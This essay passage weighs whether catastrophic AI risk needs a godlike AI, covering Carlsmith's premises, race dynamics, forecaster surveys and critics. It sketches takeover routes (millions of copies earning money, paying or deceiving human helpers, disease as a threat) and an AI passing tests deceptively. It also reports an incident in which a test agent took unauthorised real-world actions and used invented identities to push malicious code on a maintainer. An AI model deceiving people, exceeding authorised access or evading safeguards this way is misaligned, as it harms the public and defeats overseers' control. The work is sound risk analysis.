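This calculation is correct only if each figure is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. People often estimate each step separately and multiply, which treats the steps as independent, but the same discovery might make several of them easier. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that intelligence is easy to extend, in which case every step is certain, and a 20 per cent chance that it is hard, in which case each step has an even chance. Each step alone still has a 90 per cent chance, but the chance of all five is now 81 per cent.

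If five steps each have a 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold could be anything from 50 per cent, if no two ever fail together, to 90 per cent, if they either all hold or all fail. A sceptic can also make almost any prediction look unlikely by dividing it into more steps. Multiplying the probabilities of twenty steps at 90 per cent each gives only 12 per cent.

There may also be more than one route from AGI to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe four: more compute, new methods, large groups of AIs working together, and self-improvement. Developers can pursue them all at once, and progress on one can help the others.

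But different routes can share an obstacle. Suppose three independent routes can each replace the first three steps, with a 73 per cent chance of success, and all of them still need the last two, which together have an 81 per cent chance of holding. The chance that at least one route succeeds is 98 per cent, but the chance of reaching near-unlimited ability is only 79 per cent, and adding more routes can't raise it above 81 per cent. Extra routes make superhuman AI more likely, but they don't show that it could get around a limit on what anyone can do.

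### Can anyone stop it?

Competition is the best reason to think that such an AI is inevitable. Genewein and colleagues cite work by Allan Dafoe, one of their co-authors, which argues that when states compete, those that adopt technologies that increase wealth and military power tend to survive and expand, while those that refuse tend to lose influence or disappear. These technologies therefore spread whether or not they make people better off. Companies face similar pressure from rivals and investors.

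A simple game shows the problem. The numbers are invented and give the value of each outcome to one developer.

| Developer's choice | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

Each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get a payoff of 1, although both would get 3 if they paused. The problem gets worse with more developers. If ten could build a dangerous AI and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back, there would be only a 35 per cent chance that all ten held back.

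The incentive to race is weaker if winning is dangerous for the winner too. Suppose that each side gets 3 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 0 if it pauses alone. Racing alone is worth only 2, because the winner might lose control of its AI. If p is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 3p on average and racing 1 + p, so pausing is better if p is more than a half. Inspections could make a pause stable by giving each side confidence that the other is pausing. The belief that nobody can stop AI is partly self-fulfilling, because it makes each side less likely to pause.

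Attempts to restrain a technology have both succeeded and failed. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but nobody is known to have cloned a person, and many countries forbid it. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly built a vast programme to make them. AI is more like biological weapons than cloning in that it promises a large advantage over rivals. But training the most advanced models takes huge data centres, which are much harder to hide than a biological laboratory, and relatively few companies can afford them. These constraints will weaken as better algorithms reduce the cost of training.

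Three events in 2026 test the claim that nobody can stop AI. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model was reportedly more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

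So a leading company can hold back a product during a race. But OpenAI had already trained the model, and it delayed a release by weeks. It kept developing more capable AI and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would raise the limits over time, but only after showing they had adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

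Any such agreement needs a way to measure capability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which is e raised to the power of a language model's loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, offered to collaborate, but argued in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He is probably right, since loss on ordinary text doesn't reflect the gains from training on tasks.

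The proposal is evidence that competitors can at least discuss a limit in public, but not that they will accept one. OpenAI could also benefit from rules that slow its rivals.

A week earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. He can't compel any country to join. Genewein and colleagues think aligned international rules may be unrealistic, but they consider a deliberate slowdown plausible, especially after a serious accident.

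None of these events had put a binding limit on AI's capability by early December, but they are some evidence that developers have a choice. A pause might only delay powerful AI, but even a delay would show that people can affect when it arrives.

### How far do forecasters disagree?

If godlike AI were clearly inevitable, informed people should at least agree that something close to it is coming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events). The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

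In one question, respondents estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this would happen if it did. The survey's definition of AGI was stricter than the one Genewein and colleagues use. A commercially available system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

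Anthropic asked a different question in August, and published the answers in *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026).

| Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Will most of the panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when? | 80% chance; median year 2050 |
| Superforecasters | Same question | 80% chance; median year 2047 |
| Experts | When will AI succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours? | Even chance by 2030 |
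| Superforecasters | Same question | Even chance by 2028 |
| Anthropic staff | Will AI be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 91% of those who responded expect it |
| US adults | Same question | 39% expect it |

The experts' median year of 2050 assumes that the panel will eventually agree that AGI exists. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough overall chance of 40 per cent that it will agree by 2050. The experts also gave a 25 per cent chance of agreement by 2039 under the same assumption, which is about 20 per cent overall.

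Anthropic's staff may not disagree with the experts as much as the dates suggest. An AI could make one great discovery in 2030 and still be worse than a good lawyer or accountant for another 20 years. The 91 per cent is also a share of people, not a probability. The staff know more than outsiders about unreleased models, but they chose to work at an AI company and may profit from its success.

Other forecasters use milestones that AI could reach long before it outperforms professionals in every office job. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for example, predicts when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

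Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would advance. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that level in time (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance to AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, which is about 4 per cent a year if spread evenly. In 2026 AI produced the proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations that Genewein and colleagues list, and one of the Millennium Prize Problems concerns the behaviour of the Navier–Stokes equations.

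These results are a good reason to expect AGI earlier than the panel's dates. They are weaker evidence about godlike powers, because mathematics needs no laboratories, factories or clinical trials.

Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts also fell far short of claims by the heads of AI companies that superintelligence was imminent.

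The panel came closest to considering godlike AI when it estimated how AI would rank by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's scale of technological importance. On average, experts gave AI a 35 per cent chance of being comparable to electricity, a 24 per cent chance of being comparable to agriculture, and an 11 per cent chance of reaching the highest level, which Silver illustrates with the rise of humans.

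## Does the case for catastrophic risk need a godlike AI?

Two of the best-known arguments that AI could wipe out humanity, or permanently take control away from it, assume much less than a godlike AI. Neither depends on an AI that can do almost anything, let alone one that can break the laws of physics. So the low odds that these experts gave AI of mattering as much as the rise of humans are less reassuring than they would be if only a godlike AI could cause a catastrophe.

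### What Yudkowsky and Soares assume

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a sufficiently intelligent AI would develop its own goals, that these goals would bring it into conflict with people, and that people would lose. Only the last step is about how powerful the AI would be. They expect a superintelligence to beat humanity as easily as chess programs beat the best human players.

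This is a strong form of the dominance claim, because it holds that AI *would* win, not just that it could. Lawfare's review lists it among three questions the book leaves unsettled. But even the strong form only requires an AI to beat one opponent, which it could do without being able to cure ageing.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* illustrates the argument with a story about an AI called Sable. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a note by the book's authors, says the story deliberately follows an "especially slow and comprehensible" course of events, although it is entirely plausible that Sable could have become superintelligent much more easily. The story includes a global pandemic that comes in several waves, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

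The last chapter of the story goes much further, with molecular machines and stars used as sources of energy. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* describes these as the authors' best guesses about technology "pushed close to the physical limits". The chapter illustrates the claim of near-unlimited capability, but its events come after the pandemic, so a reader can doubt all of its technology and still think that Sable could have won.

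### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a more cautious argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He gave each premise a probability of coming true by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones did.

| Premise | Probability | What it assumes about AI's power |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, and afford, AI that is capable enough to be dangerous | 65% | Better than the best humans at some tasks that bring power |
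| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | Nothing more |
| AI that never seeks power against people's wishes is much harder to build than AI that merely seems good enough to use | 40% | Nothing more |
| Some of this AI seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Able to do great harm |
| It permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | The dominance claim |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Nothing more |

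Multiplied together, these figures give about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

The tasks in the first premise include scientific research, hacking, military strategy and persuasion. The AI must also make plans and understand how power over people would help it carry them out. It doesn't have to be a superintelligence or even an AGI, and it may consist of many smaller systems working together. Carlsmith deliberately chose a low threshold, so some systems that meet it might not be very threatening.

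The fifth premise could hold without a single AI ruling the world, because many competing AIs could still leave people with no say. Carlsmith also doesn't assume that AI will improve suddenly or improve itself. He warns readers not to confuse "better than human" with "arbitrarily capable".

If godlike powers made the fifth premise certain, his total would rise from 5 to about 13 per cent. That is a large increase, but most of the doubt would remain, because it concerns whether people will build such an AI and whether it will act against them.

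### How could a limited AI win?

AIs with no superhuman skills might defeat humanity through their numbers. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in the Cold Takes post *AI could defeat all of us combined* that even "merely human-level" AI could do this if its population and resources came to rival ours.

Once a developer has trained a human-level AI, it could use the same chips to run millions of copies. Suppose training takes 100 days and 10²⁹ FLOP, Forethought's old guess for GPT-6. The chips then perform about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP per second. If each copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly what Forethought's figures imply for a human brain, the chips can run nearly 12 million copies. Because the copies don't sleep, they could work as many hours as nearly 50 million people with 40-hour weeks. The number of copies could easily be ten times higher or lower, since nobody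 knows how much compute a human-level AI would need.

These copies could earn money from online work. A million of them making $100 a day each would take in $36.5 billion a year, although pay would probably fall as they flooded the market. They could spend it on more computing power or equipment. Carlsmith points out that an AI could control automated factories and power grids more easily than those that need human workers. But a chip factory costs billions of dollars and is very hard to hide.

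An AI without a body could also get people to act for it by paying, deceiving or threatening them, as human criminals do. Some of these people might not know they were working for an AI.

People might also give an AI power willingly. Carlsmith imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees far cleverer than people and keep them in a laboratory, where they work for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, plan election campaigns and find cures for cancer. Even if everyone knew the chimpanzees might seize power, some people would want their help badly enough to take the risk, and rivals who refused that help would fall behind.

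Engineered disease is a danger because disease spreads by itself. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, though nobody designed it. An AI can't catch a disease, which would give it an advantage in a conflict with humans. But if it still needed people to run power stations and replace broken chips, killing them would eventually shut it down too. It would have to wait until robots could do this work, or use the disease only as a threat. A human group with an AI's help might not care about keeping the power on, and could cause a catastrophe without the AI dominating anyone.

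All of these routes could fail. Defenders will have AI too, and Carlsmith notes that an AI that outperforms every individual may still be weaker than a large organisation with good technology. A serious attack by an AI might also lead to bans that seem unthinkable now, much as nuclear accidents led several countries to cut back on nuclear power. The routes make the dominance claim plausible, but they don't show that an AI would win.

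### Cegłowski's cats and emus

Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, thinks fear of superintelligence is a kind of religion. In a talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), he compares the imagined AI to a genie and says its believers give it all the attributes of God, including omnipotence. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended the talk in June.

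Cegłowski is right that many predictions of superintelligence come with further beliefs, such as immortality and the conquest of the galaxy. The argument he criticizes relies on recursive self-improvement, so it fails if that process stalls. But Carlsmith's argument doesn't need recursive self-improvement, so the objection that it might stall doesn't apply.

Some of Cegłowski's other objections do apply to the dominance claim. He says that Stephen Hawking, for all his intelligence, could never have talked his cat into a carrier. That is true, but Hawking could have asked someone to put the cat in it. Similarly, an AI with human helpers wouldn't have to persuade everyone.

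He also recalls that in 1932 Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat the emus ruining farmers' crops. The birds scattered, and the soldiers couldn't catch them. Paying hunters bounties worked better, and they claimed about 57,000 in six months of 1934. The story also poses a problem for Cegłowski, because an AI could scatter too. Carlsmith warns that an AI that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers might be very hard to get rid of.

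Cegłowski's best objection is that intelligence belongs to whole civilisations. He says that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, it would be centuries before they could make chips again. This is a good reason to doubt that a lone AI could quickly build everything it needed. But an AI with an internet connection could use the factories that people have already built.

Finally, he called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because nobody could test it by experiment with the technology of the time. That was fair in 2016, but researchers can now observe how capable AI agents behave, and they sometimes do so by accident.

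### Can people withhold the power?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a stronger objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, so their case doesn't depend on those capabilities having a limit. They argue that power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters, and that people can decide how much of it to give an AI.

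Engineers already have many ways to control AI. They can give a program only the access its task requires, monitor what it does, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to want such controls, because AI that nobody can control is bad for business. Among self-driving car companies, for example, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

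They reject the comparison with chess, where computers benefit enormously from their speed. They think few real tasks are like this, and predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. AI's recent proofs count against the claim that few tasks are like chess, at least in mathematics. The prediction about persuasion may be right, but an AI that pays its helpers doesn't need to persuade them to act against their own interests.

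Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI is more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who have AI to help them. This argument holds only while the AI is helping. If the most capable systems turned against people, we could no longer count those systems' abilities as our own.

The main disagreement is about whether people will keep the controls in place. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI would have to prove reliable at minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. Carlsmith replies, in effect, that an AI that understood the tests would have a reason to behave well until it passed them. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such deception an engineering problem, and point out that developers can look inside a model. They leave military AI out of their analysis, although armies may have the strongest reasons to give AI more power.

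Unlike the charge of religion, their objection threatens the dominance claim, because even a very capable AI can't win if people withhold enough power from it. But this is a reason for confidence only if people actually withhold that power.

### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. It let them use the internet and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to measure the most they could do.

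AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

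The agent was trying to complete its task, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In some runs, faulty instructions had led the agents to believe that there was no permitted solution, but other agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed.

An AI evidently doesn't need superhuman powers to do something its operators never wanted, since human criminals also write malicious code and open fake accounts. But the incident is not evidence that Mythos 5 could take over the world. Its plan failed against an attentive reviewer, and AISI shut down every run within an hour of the alarm. None of the agents tried to break out of the sealed-off computers they ran on, and they were seeking the solution to a puzzle, not lasting control.

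AISI couldn't be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed the scenario was fictional. It also cautioned that it had seen only a few such events, with internet access on and the usual filters off, so it couldn't say how likely the behaviour was in other conditions.

The incident gives some support to both sides of the argument about withholding power. Ordinary precautions worked, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But AISI, which specialises in AI safety, had given the agents more access than they needed and had no system for watching them as they worked. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It has since begun to tighten its controls.

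### Two mistakes about safety

Someone who pictures every dangerous AI as godlike may conclude that safeguards are pointless. On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say we couldn't just pull the plug, because a smart AI "escapes before you know there's an issue." That might be true of a superintelligence, but it wasn't true of Mythos 5. Rather than giving up, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody should build a superintelligence.

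Against a limited AI, imperfect safeguards can achieve a lot. Suppose that an attack has to get past four of them, and that each independently stops 70 per cent of attacks. The chance that an attack gets past all four is

0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008

or 0.8 per cent. If the AI could try 100 times, however, it would have about a 56 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The defenders therefore have to respond to the failures as well, for example by shutting the AI down after the first one. The safeguards would also do worse if they shared a weakness that the AI could find.

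Even if superintelligence were still a long way off, a much weaker AI could do serious damage, so it is also a mistake to think that AI must be safe because it won't become godlike. The computer scientist Cal Newport comes close to this mistake in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, where he says he will start worrying about Tyrannosaurus paddocks once someone convinces him that we are close to cloning dinosaurs. He supports this by pointing to AI's weakness at programming, but that evidence is now out of date.

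People who have heard that AI will be a god, and then learn that it can't be, may stop listening to more modest warnings. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei complains that some of the least sensible people became the most prominent voices on AI risk in 2023 and 2024, and that their quasi-religious language made a backlash inevitable. He thinks politicians have since become more interested in AI's opportunities than in its risks. Amodei runs an AI company and benefits if people regard its approach as the sensible one, but the backlash he describes is plausible.

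Cegłowski himself gives a good example of how a correct refutation can mislead. He wanted people to pay more attention to the harm AI was already doing, such as helping companies and governments watch everyone. He compared those who worry about superintelligence to atomic scientists so worried about setting fire to the atmosphere that they forget they are also building nuclear weapons. The Los Alamos physicists were right that the atmosphere wouldn't burn, but the bomb they built destroyed Hiroshima.
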